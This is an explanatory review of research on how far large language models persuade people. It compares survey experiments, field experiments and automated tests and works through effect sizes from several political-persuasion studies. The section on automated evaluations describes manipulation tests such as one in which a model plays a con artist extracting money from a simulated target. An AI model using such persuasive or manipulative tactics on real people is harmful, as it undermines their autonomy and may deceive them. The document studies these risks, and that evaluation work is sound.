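# Survey Experiments and Field Evidence on AI Persuasion

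## Kinds of evidence, from automated scores to election results

AI persuasion is the use of artificial intelligence to change what people believe or do. The AI is nearly always a large language model, a program that learns from huge amounts of text to write and converse, such as the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A persuader can have a model write a leaflet or a social media post, or let it talk with people and answer each person's objections as they come up. Political campaigns, charities, health agencies and fraudsters all have a use for this. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) notes that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists harmful manipulation among the risks that makers of the most capable models commit to assessing.

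Most of what researchers know about AI persuasion comes from online studies in which paid participants chat with a model and report their opinions before and after. Some other evidence is cheaper and involves no people, and some comes from ordinary life and is much harder to collect. Understanding any of it requires a handful of statistical terms, which are easiest to learn from an example small enough to work out in your head.

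### A library tax, with invented numbers

Suppose a town with 20,000 voters will soon vote on a tax to fund its library. A researcher recruits 1,000 residents, pays each a few dollars, and has a computer randomly assign them to two groups of 500. One group chats with a model that argues for the tax, and the other chats with the same model about gardening. Random assignment means the groups start out alike on average in age, politics, fondness for libraries and everything else, including things nobody measured. The researcher uses the gardening group as the control group, to estimate what would have happened without the persuasion.

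Before the chats, 44% of each group favour the tax. Afterwards, 56% of the tax group and 46% of the gardening group do. The persuasion effect is the gap between the groups at the end, 10 percentage points. The tax group rose by 12 points, but 2 of those are not counted because the gardening group rose by 2 without hearing any arguments, perhaps because answering the question once got them thinking. A percentage point, or pp, is the unit of difference between two percentages, and researchers also use it for one point on an opinion scale from 0 to 100. It is easy to confuse with a percentage change. Going from 46% to 56% is a rise of 10 percentage points, but it means about 22% more supporters.

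The measured effect depends heavily on what the control group gets. If those 500 people had read a good leaflet for the tax and ended at 52%, the same chatbot would have had a measured effect of only 4 points. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, by Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), the control group chatted with an AI about something neutral. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study by Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), instead gave its control group cards that already leaned towards one side, so its figures measure what a conversation adds to slanted reading material. In *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, Tappin interprets the literature as showing that recent chatbots have consistently large effects compared with no persuasion and smaller ones compared with static text, while the comparison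 with video advertisements is mixed.

In a real campaign, the library's supporters might pick 10,000 of the 20,000 voters at random, send each a link to the chatbot, and leave the rest alone. If 200 people (2%) click and have the conversation, and it moves them by the same 10 points, the campaign gains 20 supporters, or 0.2 points averaged over the 10,000 people targeted. This average is the effect per person targeted, which statisticians call the intention-to-treat effect. It has to include the 9,800 who ignored the link, because only the choice of who received one was random. People who already support the library are more likely to click, so comparing the clickers with everybody else would count support they already had as an effect of the chatbot.

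Whether the 10 points would hold among those 200 is a question of external validity, the degree to which a result holds for people, settings and times other than those studied. EGAP's *10 Things You Need to Know About External Validity*, a guide from a network of researchers who run experiments on politics, describes the classic worry that results from college students in a laboratory may not carry over to anyone else. Here, people who open a political link unpaid may differ from people who are paid to answer surveys.

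### The kinds of evidence in order of closeness to real influence

Automated scores are the least direct evidence of real influence, because usually no person takes part. A model tries to persuade a second model that plays the listener, and a rule or a third model scores the attempt. In OpenAI's MakeMePay test, the model plays a con artist, and the score is the number of dollars the simulated target hands over. Such tests are easy to repeat on many models, and they can cover schemes that no ethics board would allow on people. They can't show whether a person would react as the simulated listener does.

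There is good reason to doubt it. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, had language models judge replies from an online forum where the original posters had confirmed whether each reply changed their view. The models' agreement with the posters was between 0.079 and 0.178, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The automated tests don't agree much with each other either. Dementaviciute and colleagues ran nine of them on the same fifteen models, and seven different models ranked first on at least one test. Across the eight tests that gave stable results, the average correlation between two rankings was 0.25, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. Among the five most advanced models it was zero. Refusals explain part of this. When asked to argue for a false claim, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol corrected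 the claim in 64% of its texts, which lowered its score. When it did argue as instructed, it convinced the simulated reader 91% of the time, against 63% for the median model. A low score on a manipulation test may therefore reflect unwillingness rather than a lack of ability.

In rating studies, people read a text and judge how persuasive it seems, which takes minutes and needs no control group. But raters can call a text persuasive without changing their own minds. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) notes that perceived and actual effectiveness rarely correlate, and it criticizes OpenAI's 2024 risk assessment of its o1 model for relying mainly on perceived persuasiveness. It argues that such ratings could overestimate or underestimate actual persuasion. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language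 Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) suggests that overestimation is more likely, since raters may give the answer that sounds right or respond to a situation they are only imagining.

Survey experiments on opinions fix that problem. A survey experiment randomly assigns recruited, usually paid, participants to different versions of an online questionnaire. The random assignment lets researchers interpret differences in the answers, as EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments* explains. The library study was a hypothetical example. A real one, *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), had 12,988 participants from Prolific, a company that supplies people for online research. The cost is modest. Chen and colleagues put a chatbot conversation on Prolific at about $2.39, including the participant's pay, the company's fee and computing,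 so ten thousand conversations cost roughly $24,000.

These experiments don't show whether anyone would have had the conversation unpaid. Participants must read or converse to complete the study, a design researchers call forced exposure. In *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM‐Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) argue that because chatbot conversations vary, participants in the "same" condition receive quite different treatments, and the average effect hides how each person responded. They read transcripts of DebunkBot, a chatbot that argues against conspiracy theories, and found participants dismissing it as gullible for trusting official sources.

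Some survey experiments also measure actions, though their participants come from similar panels and are still on paid time. Hackenburg and colleagues sent willing participants to a separate website to sign a real petition with their name and email address, and counted only those who finished. In nine studies with 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India, Akbulut and colleagues likewise offered petitions and choices with money at stake. Most of the extra cost is the money that participants give away or stand to win. These designs identify people who say they agree but then do nothing. They still can't show what happens without the "captive attention" that Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge in their study, and signing a petition is a much smaller step than changing a vote.

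A field experiment also uses random assignment, but it takes place where people would ordinarily encounter the message, such as at the door, in the post, in a customer service chat, or on a discussion forum. Platform trials are field experiments run inside an online service. The outcome may be a purchase, a donation, a vote, or an answer to a later survey that seems unrelated to the message. On the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, researchers posted AI-written comments to unsuspecting users and counted "deltas", the marks users give to comments that changed their view.

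*The Design of Field Experiments With Survey Outcomes* (Broockman, Kalla and Sekhon, 2017) describes the common designs for trials that deliver a message in the real world and measure its effect by survey as often prohibitively expensive, vulnerable to bias and ethically troublesome. The library town illustrates the expense. Two random groups of 10,000 voters, neither of which heard any argument, would typically differ by about 0.7 points by chance, much more than a true effect of 0.2. Detecting an effect that small four times out of five would take close to two million people, about a hundred times the town's electorate. A field experiment that finds "no effect" may therefore have been too small to detect one. When a field experiment does find an effect, it shows that effect only on one platform, at one time.

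The last kind of evidence comes from election periods and includes vote counts, polls, and records of what AI-made material circulated and who saw it. This evidence is observational, meaning that it records what happened without random assignment by a researcher. It covers the population that people worry about, and much of it costs little because somebody collects it anyway. But an election happens once, with thousands of influences and no control group, and a persuader's 20 extra supporters can't be detected in the count. List (2026), in *Don't Give Up on Lab Experiments*, warns of the difficulty of identifying causes in "data the world happens to provide". Some writing about AI and electorates is therefore more forecast than measurement. For instance, *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) predicts that public opinion will remain hard to shift durably at scale, partly because most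 people will go on consuming little political news.

### Why closer is not always better

Control over causes tends to fall as realism rises, so this order is not a ranking of quality. In the library survey, the researcher knows who chatted, for how long, and what the model wrote. In the town, some voters open the link and soon leave, others forward it to a neighbour, and a rival group knocks on doors the same week. An election result is the most realistic evidence of influence, but its causes are the hardest to identify. List treats laboratory and field designs as complements because the laboratory provides the conditions for tracing a cause, while the field experiment captures how people behave when nobody has arranged the setting.

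The pattern has exceptions. *Why a Trade-Off?*, an article on the philosophy of experiments, criticises the habit of equating the laboratory with control and the field with generality, and this criticism seems right. Random assignment works as well on a doorstep as in a questionnaire, provided the researcher can track who received which treatment. Field results also may not generalise. A trial in one town may be a poor guide to a national election, whereas a survey experiment repeated in several countries at least shows how much the results vary; Akbulut and colleagues found persistent differences between their Western and Indian participants. And typing to a chatbot at home during a survey is much like doing so on any other evening, except that the survey is the reason for the conversation.

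### One conversation and a whole population

People who cite persuasion studies often confuse how much one conversation moves the person who has it with how much a persuader can move a population. In the library town, the first effect was 10 points and the second was 0.2 points, a fiftyfold difference due entirely to participation. Chen and colleagues build their framework on the political scientist John Zaller's distinction between receiving a message and then accepting or rejecting it, and they observe that research on language models has focused almost entirely on acceptance. The effect on a population also depends on opposing messages, how quickly the effect fades, and whether changed opinions lead to action.

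A weak message can have a larger effect per person targeted than a strong one if more people see it. If the library's supporters replaced the chatbot with a short video that 60% of their targets watched and that moved each viewer by one point, the effect per person targeted would be 0.6 points, three times the chatbot's effect. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues more generally that widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, while even very persuasive messages are rarely tens of times more persuasive than average ones.

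Companies use survey results as an early warning of AI risk. Google DeepMind, for example, reported results from the work of Akbulut and colleagues in its safety documents for Gemini 3 Pro. Survey experiments appeal to companies because they can be run before a model is released, when there is no evidence from real use. But a persuasion effect of 10 points does not predict a 10-point swing in an election, and anyone who reads it that way will raise a false alarm.

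The opposite error worries me-too readers of safety reports less than it should.

Exposure to AI persuasion can grow while survey scores stay the same. If participation in the library town rose from 2% to 40%, say because the chatbot was built into an app that people already used every day, the effect per person targeted would rise from 0.2 to 4 points, with the same model and the same 10 points per conversation. A forced-exposure study can't detect that change, because everyone in it takes part by design. Chen and colleagues add that chatbots will very likely become more persuasive as users come to trust them over time, which a single-conversation experiment also misses. Assessing mass persuasion therefore also requires measuring how many people have such conversations by choice. That measure matters less for a fraudster targeting one lonely pensioner, because once the pensioner is talking,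 the outcome depends mostly on the effect of the conversation.

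## What survey experiments do and what they find

Survey experiments are best at measuring how much one conversation changes a participant's views. Most of the commonly cited figures come from four papers. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, a 2025 *Science* paper, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 people in Britain discuss politics with one of 19 models. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, a *Nature* paper of December 2025, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had chatbots argue for real candidates during campaigns in the United States, Canada and Poland. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* tests seven newer models and compares some of them directly with a campaign video. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared AI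 with champion debaters and professional canvassers. Hackenburg led both this study and the *Science* study, and the two share much of their method.

### One experiment from start to finish

The expert study shows how such an experiment works. The researchers recruited adults through Prolific and paid them about £12 an hour. They opened the study in four-hour windows because the human persuaders had to be online at the same time as the participants. Each participant saw one of ten statements about British policy and answered three questions about it on scales from 0 to 100. The researchers used the average of the three answers as the measure of the participant's starting opinion.

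Software then randomly assigned each participant to an AI persuader, a human persuader or a control group, which chatted with ChatGPT-4o about something non-political. The researchers didn't tell participants whether their partner was a person or a machine. The two sides took strict turns, for at least two exchanges and at most ten. The typical persuasive conversation lasted six exchanges and 14 minutes. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to prevent human persuaders from using text from a chatbot. Afterwards, participants answered the same three questions again.

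Hackenburg and colleagues excluded people who left before the conversation began or failed an attention check. Between 4% and 5% of the rest dropped out before giving a second rating. In the first two studies, more of them dropped out of conversations with humans than of conversations with AI, which matters because random assignment only guarantees similar groups if the groups stay whole. The researchers therefore recalculated AI's lead under unfavourable assumptions about the missing people, and it stayed above zero.

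Instead of simply subtracting one group's average from the other's, as in the library town, the researchers used a regression, which does the same job with less noise:

second rating = constant + b × first rating + issue + group + c × earlier conversations + persuader + participant + error

The "group" term is the persuasion effect. The formula includes the first rating because somebody who starts at 80 will probably end near 80 whatever anyone says to them, and adjusting for this makes it possible to detect much smaller differences between groups. The issue term adjusts for some policies being more popular than others. People could take part several times on different issues, so the formula also includes the number of earlier conversations they had. The last two named terms adjust for some persuaders being better than others and for one person's answers resembling each other.

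Across the first two studies, the AI group ended 13.9 points above the control group. These points measure distance on a scale, not the share of people who changed sides. A 14-point effect could mean that everyone moved from 40 to 54, crossing the midpoint, or that everyone moved from 70 to 84 and nobody switched sides. Among participants who began opposed to the statement, 48% of those who talked with an AI ended up in favour, compared with 24% to 34% for the different kinds of human persuader.

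### How far a conversation moves opinion

The *Science* study has the widest range of models and topics, with 707 political issues and more than 91,000 conversations. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinion by 11.8 points compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. GPT-4.5 moved it by 10.5, Grok-3 by 9.1, and an older GPT-4o by 8.6. The two versions of GPT-4o are thought to be the same size, so the difference between them seems to come from post-training, the later stage of development in which a company adjusts how a model behaves. Size mattered less, as a tenfold increase in the computing used to train a model went with 1.6 more points. Telling the model about the participant's views or background added only 0.4 points on average, surprisingly little given how much people have worried about AI tailoring its arguments to each voter.

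Hackenburg and colleagues also tried to make models more persuasive. They trained a second model to predict how much a reply would shift the participant's view, had the chatbot draft at least a dozen replies at each turn, and sent the one with the highest prediction. This added 2.3 points for openly available models and made one with 8 billion parameters, small by current standards, as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. Combining the most persuasive options had an estimated effect of 15.9 points, and 26.1 points among people who had disagreed at the start.

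Chatbots shifted opinions about presidential candidates less than opinions about a ballot measure. Lin and colleagues ran an experiment in the United States with 2,306 participants between August and November 2024. Each participant exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), a commentary published alongside the paper, reports that support moved by 2 to 3 points on a 0–100 scale. When the same team had chatbots argue about a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, the effect reached double digits.

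The effects in Canada and Poland were closer in size to the effect on the ballot measure. Lin and colleagues asked participants whom they would vote for if the election were held that day, and compared people who had talked with opposing chatbots. In the United States, the two groups differed by 3.1 percentage points in the share choosing Harris and by 2.2 in the share choosing Trump. In Canada, with the ordinary version of the chatbot, the gaps were 8.4 points for Mark Carney and 9.8 for Pierre Poilievre, and in Poland they were 9.5 for Rafał Trzaskowski and 6.3 for Karol Nawrocki.

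In the published peer review of *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, the researchers told the journal's referees that a few more facts made little difference to Americans because they had already heard so much about Trump and, to a lesser extent, Harris. This prior-exposure explanation is plausible, but participants weren't randomly assigned to countries, which also differ in their parties, their candidates and how firmly people hold their loyalties.

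*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* reports what appear to be the largest effects. Across four models, a chatbot raised the share of participants who supported in-state college tuition for illegal immigrants by 20.3 percentage points, and the share who opposed a $15 minimum wage by 13.6. In a second experiment, with 6,157 people and newer models, the chatbot always argued against the view the participant had just stated. The share of participants converted was higher than in the control condition by 18.7 points with Claude Sonnet 4.5, 15.6 with GPT-5, 14.7 with Gemini 3 and 11.8 with Grok 4.

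These figures are not directly comparable with the 13.9 points in the expert study. Participants rated their agreement on a five-step scale, but the researchers counted only whether each person was on the supporting side. Someone who moves from slight opposition to slight support therefore counts as a new supporter, while a move from strong to mild opposition isn't counted at all. This can make an effect look bigger or smaller, depending on how many people start near the middle, so a 20-point rise in supporters doesn't mean that Claude or GPT was more persuasive here than the models that scored 14 elsewhere.

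### AI against people who persuade for a living

Outarguing a random survey participant is a weak test of a chatbot's persuasiveness, so Hackenburg and colleagues recruited skilled persuaders for the expert study. They ran a four-round tournament among 1,154 Prolific workers and invited roughly the top tenth back. They also recruited 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions, who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They let the debaters choose the issues and paid them for about eight hours of research. They also hired 19 canvassers from a British fundraising firm at £140 an hour. The typical canvasser had held about 10,000 conversations in their career. The most persuasive people in these three groups could win up to £1,000.

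| Persuader | Points above the neutral chat |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen Prolific workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI held to human speed and length | about 9.7 |
| AI without limits | 13 to 14, depending on which studies are pooled |

None of the human persuaders had an estimated effect above the AI average once the researchers allowed for chance. Forty-three debaters returned for two four-hour coaching sessions with a tool that let them argue with the AI, read its instructions, see how far each of their past conversations had moved the other person, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. They then improved by 1.0 point, which the researchers couldn't distinguish from no improvement.

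Making the AI reply more slowly and briefly closed the gap. By default, it replied in under a second with an average of 294 words, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers made the AI wait about 92 seconds and write about 55 words, it lost 4.2 points and tied with the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6).

This contest is between strangers typing to each other, which favors a language model. Debaters and canvassers who speak in person also use their voices and faces, and people often take political cues from friends they already trust. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that AI's lead may not extend to those settings.

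### Why the number of claims matters

Both Hackenburg studies trace AI's persuasiveness to the quantity of information it supplies, which the researchers measured by counting fact-checkable claims. In the *Science* study, they randomly assigned models one of eight strategies, such as storytelling, appealing to the participant's moral values, or supplying facts and evidence. Telling models to supply facts worked best, moving opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when models were simply told to be persuasive. Strategies that produced more claims also tended to be more persuasive, by about 0.30 points per extra claim. Across all the conditions the researchers varied, the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion.

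The relation was tighter in the expert study, where the average number of claims in a condition predicted 89% of the variation in persuasion across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders. Holding the AI to human speed and length cut its claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Participants thought the slower AI seemed more human, but they rated it nearly 12 points lower on the strength of its arguments and on how much they had learned. Their ratings of how understood they felt and how much they enjoyed the chat fell by about half as much.

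If every claim added 0.30 points, the AI should have lost 7.5 points when it made 25 fewer, but it lost only 4.2. Later claims therefore probably add less than early ones. The expert study accordingly uses the logarithm of the number of claims, which means that each doubling adds about the same amount. Going from 12 claims to 37 is roughly 1.6 doublings, or 2.6 points per doubling. Coaching increased the debaters' claims by 54%, about 0.6 of a doubling, so they should have gained 1.6 points. They gained 1.0, which is well within the margin of error.

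The number of claims explains AI's advantage over people at full speed better than it explains the slowed-down AI's tie with the coached debaters. The debaters' 54% increase was only 1.6 claims, which implies that they went from about three per conversation to between four and five. The slowed-down AI made about twelve but was no more persuasive. At 2.6 points per doubling of claims, it should have won by 3 or 4 points. Perhaps the debaters chose better claims, or made arguments that the fact-checking software didn't count.

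The experiment also can't isolate what affected persuasion, because the time and word limits changed the AI's speed, the length of its replies and the number of claims all at once. Hackenburg and colleagues find that the number of claims predicts persuasion better than the number of words does, but they leave open why. Each claim might persuade a little, more claims might raise the odds of including one that the person cares about, or people might take a long list of points as a sign of a strong case.

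Accuracy seems to have little to do with persuasion. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims, and participants' suspicion that their partner was making things up had almost no relation to how much their partner got wrong. In the *Science* study, telling the March 2025 GPT-4o to use facts and evidence lowered the share of its claims that were accurate from 78% to 62%. Telling one model to invent information did not make it more persuasive, so inaccuracy seems to be a by-product of making more claims.

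Evidence from other teams is mixed. Lin and colleagues told some chatbots in Canada and Poland to avoid facts and evidence. In Canada, the rise in people intending to vote for Poilievre after the conversation shrank from 7.2 points to 2.5, but the instruction made no clear difference to vote choice for Carney or for either Polish candidate. In the peer review of *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, a referee objected that the instruction also forbade rationality and critical thinking, and so amounted to lobotomising the model. If so, the experiment did not isolate the effect of removing facts and evidence.

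*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* is the more serious challenge, because its first experiment reused the exact facts-and-evidence instruction from the *Science* study and found no overall benefit. The effect of such an instruction depended on the model. In the second experiment, it made Claude Sonnet 4.5 more persuasive (20.3 points against 17.4) and GPT-5 much less persuasive (11.0 against 20.4). A model also rated how prominently each conversation used sources and numbers, and these ratings were unrelated to how far people moved. Suggestions for action, such as calling a representative, were associated with much larger shifts. The ratings used a five-step prominence scale, which is cruder than a count, and a chatbot may suggest action because the person already sounds convinced. Even so, the advice to use many facts didn't carry over to this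 study's different models, American participants and two issues. I would treat the claim count as a good description of the British experiments and a likely but unproven explanation of AI persuasion in general.

### Where few people would read 300-word replies

At 294 words a reply, a participant receives about 1,750 words over six exchanges, the length of a magazine article. People who have agreed to take part in a study will read that much, but far fewer will read it in a text message from a campaign or in the replies under a post.

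With shorter replies, the AI kept about 70% of its effect. On these figures, it was still more persuasive than the canvassers and twice as persuasive as an ordinary Prolific worker, but it no longer outperformed world-class debaters who had trained for weeks. Matching those debaters could still make it very useful to campaigns, since few have a team of them to send text messages.

The limits were also stricter than most real ones. A phone screen or comment box restricts the length of an AI's replies but doesn't require it to wait a minute and a half before answering. The expert study didn't test short replies sent instantly. These might persuade more than the slowed-down replies, because people wouldn't lose interest while waiting, or they might do no better, if persuasion depends on how much information gets across.

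Even the short version ran inside a paid study, where participants sat through those waits and still completed more than six exchanges on average. Participants in the *Science* study earned a fixed fee after two exchanges but stayed for an average of seven, so most of the conversation was in a sense voluntary. This shows that people who have started will often continue, but not how many would start unpaid. Hackenburg and colleagues themselves say that 14 minutes of sustained typing would be hard to reproduce outside a paid survey.

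### Compared with what?

All of the largest effects come from comparing a chatbot with a control group that got no persuasion. Like the library chatbot's 10-point effect, they shrink when the control group gets some persuasion too.

In the *Science* study, reading a static message was about two-thirds as persuasive as talking with the chatbot. A 200-word message written by GPT-4.5 moved participants by 6.9 points, and conversation added another 3.6. With GPT-4o, the message moved them by 6.1 points and conversation added 2.9. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither interactive nor tailored AI messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. These results conflict less than they seem to, because a difference of about three points is easy to miss without a very large sample like the one in the *Science* study.

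For the immigration issue, *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* randomly assigned some participants to a video advertisement of 30 to 60 seconds in which a person made the case for in-state tuition. The video raised support by 13.5 points, while the chatbots raised it by 20.3, or 6.8 points more. But the chatbots took up much more of each person's time, with conversations of seven turns in which the chatbot wrote about 600 words.

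The minimum wage comparison is weaker. The video failed to load and participants saw a blank page, so the researchers moved them into the control group and used an estimate of the video's effect from an earlier study by some of the same team. Reweighting the earlier data to resemble the new participants lowered that estimate from 9.7 points to 5.9, compared with 13.6 for the chatbots. The study therefore directly compared chatbots with a video on only one issue, argued in one direction.

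The *Nature* paper's comparison with advertising is even less direct. Lin and colleagues didn't show anyone an advertisement, but compared their results with the effects of advertisements in other people's earlier experiments. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* criticises this because both the participants and the settings differed. One referee of the *Nature* paper also asked for more caution about its claim that chatbots beat traditional advertisements. Vargiu and Nai, who were also referees, repeat the claim in their commentary and put the realistic effect of political advertising on vote choice at under one point. But a short video also scored 13.5 points in a survey, so much of the gap between under one point for advertising and 14 or 20 points for a chatbot must come from asking about a policy instead of a candidate, and from surveying people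 immediately afterwards.

The headline figures in the *Nature* paper compare people who heard opposite cases, such as those who talked with a pro-Harris chatbot and those who talked with a pro-Trump one, so each gap combines the effects of both chatbots. Among people who talked with the pro-Harris chatbot, the share choosing Harris rose by 2.1 points from before the conversation to after it, compared with a gap of 3.1 points between the two groups. For Carney, the rise was 5.0 points and the gap was 8.4. The smaller figures are a better guide to what a campaign would gain from its own chatbot, though they have no control group to show how much voting intentions would have changed anyway.

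Tappin, a co-author of both Hackenburg studies, has argued that the consequences of AI persuasion depend on the counterfactual, meaning what the same people would otherwise have seen or heard. No single comparison is therefore correct in every case. Suppose a campaign gets 100 people to talk with a chatbot about in-state tuition. With the same model and conversations, the American figures imply about 20 more supporters if all of them would otherwise have seen nothing, about 7 if all would have watched the campaign's video, and 13 or 14 if half would have watched the video and half would have seen nothing.

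The same reasoning applies to harm. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that a chatbot's mistakes matter relative to what it replaces, and much ordinary political advocacy is selective or misleading. A chatbot that is right 80% of the time could leave voters better informed if it replaces a dishonest leaflet, but worse informed if it replaces a good newspaper. Survey experiments can measure the effect against any comparison the researchers choose, but they can't establish which comparison is realistic, because that depends on how people spend their time outside a study. The expert study lists this among the open questions for researchers.

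### Do participants say what researchers want to hear?

Even if every number so far is accurate, participants may not have changed their minds. They rate a statement, spend ten minutes with a partner who plainly wants them to agree with it, and then answer the same questions again, so they can easily guess what the study is about. In the *Nature* experiments, participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). Some may have moved the slider a little out of politeness, or because they thought a good participant would.

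Using a neutral, non-political chat as the comparison doesn't control for participants giving the answers they think the researchers want, because only the people who have just heard an argument have any idea which way the researchers might want them to move.

Comparisons between persuaders are more useful. In the expert study, every participant assigned a persuader got the same kind of hint, a partner arguing for the statement, and wasn't told whether that partner was AI. If politeness explained the results, canvassers should have had about as much effect as chatbots. Even if the entire 4.7-point effect of ordinary Prolific workers were politeness, AI would still be 8.2 points ahead of them. A sceptic could answer that a longer and more forceful argument also gives a stronger hint. This could explain some of the lead, but it's hard to believe it explains most of it. The same reasoning applies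 to experiments that changed only the chatbot's instructions. People in the *Science* study changed their views more when the model supplied facts than when it told stories, although the position it argued for was equally obvious.

Participants also shifted their answers on the psychedelics ballot measure but mostly not on Trump and Harris. Politeness doesn't obviously explain this difference, since polite participants could have adjusted their answers on the candidates just as easily. However, people may be willing to humour a researcher about a ballot measure they have barely thought about but not about a candidate they detest. In that case, the bias would be worst on low-profile issues, where the measured effects are largest.

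Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later and still found a small effect, which they consider hard to explain by inattention or a wish to please. This is good evidence that some people really changed their minds. It can't show that all of the much larger initial shift was real, because a bias in people's answers could also fade as they forgot the conversation.

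*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,500 participants in which disclosing that the chatbot intended to persuade reduced its effect. The study was about labelling rules, but a fairly natural inference is that participants were not mainly trying to oblige the researchers. The disclosure would have made obliging easier by telling them what the chatbot was trying to do, yet it made them harder to persuade. They may still have been obliging the researchers in another way, by showing the wariness that a warning seems to call for.

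None of this measures the bias directly. Researchers could do so by telling a random half of participants which result the study was meant to produce and checking whether their answers shifted toward it. Until someone does that with these chatbots, it seems reasonable to trust the differences between persuaders more than the total effect measured for each, and to suspect that a few of the 14 points in the expert study come from participants trying to please the researchers.

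## How survey effects carried over to the field before AI chatbots

Psychologists were already trying to explain the gap between experiments and real audiences in the 1950s. Carl Hovland, who led research on persuasion at Yale, described it in *Reconciling Conflicting Results Derived from Experimental and Survey Studies of Attitude Change* (1959). In experiments, a single message often changed the opinions of a third to a half of the audience. But researchers who interviewed voters during the 1940 presidential campaign estimated that the campaign had changed the political position of only about 5% of them. Hovland's "survey studies" were interviews like these, with people who had seen or heard the messages in ordinary life, rather than survey experiments in the modern sense.

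Hovland thought both sets of results could be right, because they came from different situations. People in an experiment have to listen, while people at home mostly follow the side they already agree with, which leaves little to change. Experimenters usually measure opinion straight after the message, while interviewers often wait weeks. Experimenters also prefer topics on which opinions can change, whereas interviewers ask about things people care deeply about, such as how they vote. In the experiments of Hovland's time, the listeners were typically students, and hearing the message in a classroom gave it some of a teacher's authority. Outside experiments, people also discuss the message afterwards with friends and family, who tend to share their original view and may pull them back to it.

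Most of these reasons still apply to a paid chat on Prolific, although the participants are now adults of all ages. Hovland couldn't tell how much each reason mattered, because the studies he compared differed in all these ways at once. Finding out requires testing the same message in both settings, which political scientists did about fifty years later.

### The same facts in a questionnaire and in the news

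Barabas and Jerit (2010), in *Are Survey Experiments Externally Valid?*, used two announcements by the US government. In April 2007, the trustees of Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older people, warned about its finances, and journalists reported that it would run out of money before Social Security, the state pension programme. In October 2008, the immigration service introduced a new citizenship test. Before each announcement, the researchers gave a random subset of their survey sample a short text with the facts they expected journalists to report. After the news coverage, they asked the same questions of people who hadn't seen the text.

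In the surveys, the text produced increases of 15 and 22 percentage points in the share of people who knew that Medicare would run short first, and of 15 points in the share who knew about the new test. After the real announcements, the share of the public as a whole answering correctly changed by only −2, +3 and +1 points, and the researchers could not distinguish any of these changes from zero.

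Most people had probably never come across the facts, because only about 30% of one Medicare sample and 27% of the citizenship sample relied on a news source that had reported them. People likely to have seen the coverage gained an average of 11 points of knowledge relative to everyone else, about two-thirds of the 17-point average in the survey experiments. Barabas and Jerit suspect that competing news explains some of the gap. The Medicare warning came out the week former Russian president Boris Yeltsin died, and the citizenship test competed with a presidential election and a bank rescue.

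Effects on beliefs seemed to carry over much less well than effects on knowledge. The survey text moved beliefs, such as whether Medicare was in crisis, by 7 points on average, while the news moved them by only 1 point among people likely to have seen it. Perhaps people think through what a paragraph implies when they read it and then answer questions about it, but don't do the same when they half-watch the evening news.

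That 1-point average depends heavily on one survey. It combines effects of 8, −6 and 2 points, and the −6 comes from a survey with no question about which news people followed, so the researchers used a college degree as a sign of exposure. Without that survey, the averages are 5 points for the news and 8.5 for the text. The samples were also so small that, if the news had moved beliefs as much as the text did, the three comparisons would have had only 54%, 38% and 40% chances of detecting it. The study is therefore much better evidence that news fails to reach people than that it fails to change the beliefs of those it reaches.

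### The same newspaper in a laboratory and at home

Jerit, Barabas and Clifford (2013), in *Comparing Contemporaneous Laboratory and Field Experiments on Media Effects*, randomly assigned 12,000 registered voters around Tallahassee, the capital of Florida, to a laboratory or a field experiment. They offered half of the voters $30 to come to a university laboratory. The 417 who came either went straight to a questionnaire or first read four stories from the local newspaper, largely about Governor Rick Scott's plans to cut state jobs and benefits. The researchers gave a random half of the other 6,000 a free month of the Sunday paper, with a flyer saying they had won it in a draw. After two issues containing the same stories had arrived, they mailed the questionnaire to all 6,000, and 1,135 people returned it.

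In the laboratory, 32% of people who hadn't read the stories approved of Scott, compared with 23% of those who had. At home, approval was 26% without the newspaper and 27% with it. Across all 17 questions, effects averaged about 3 points larger in the laboratory than at home, but that average understates the difference because several questions were about things the stories barely mentioned, if at all. On the five questions that all four stories addressed, the effects averaged about 8 points in the laboratory and less than 1 at home.

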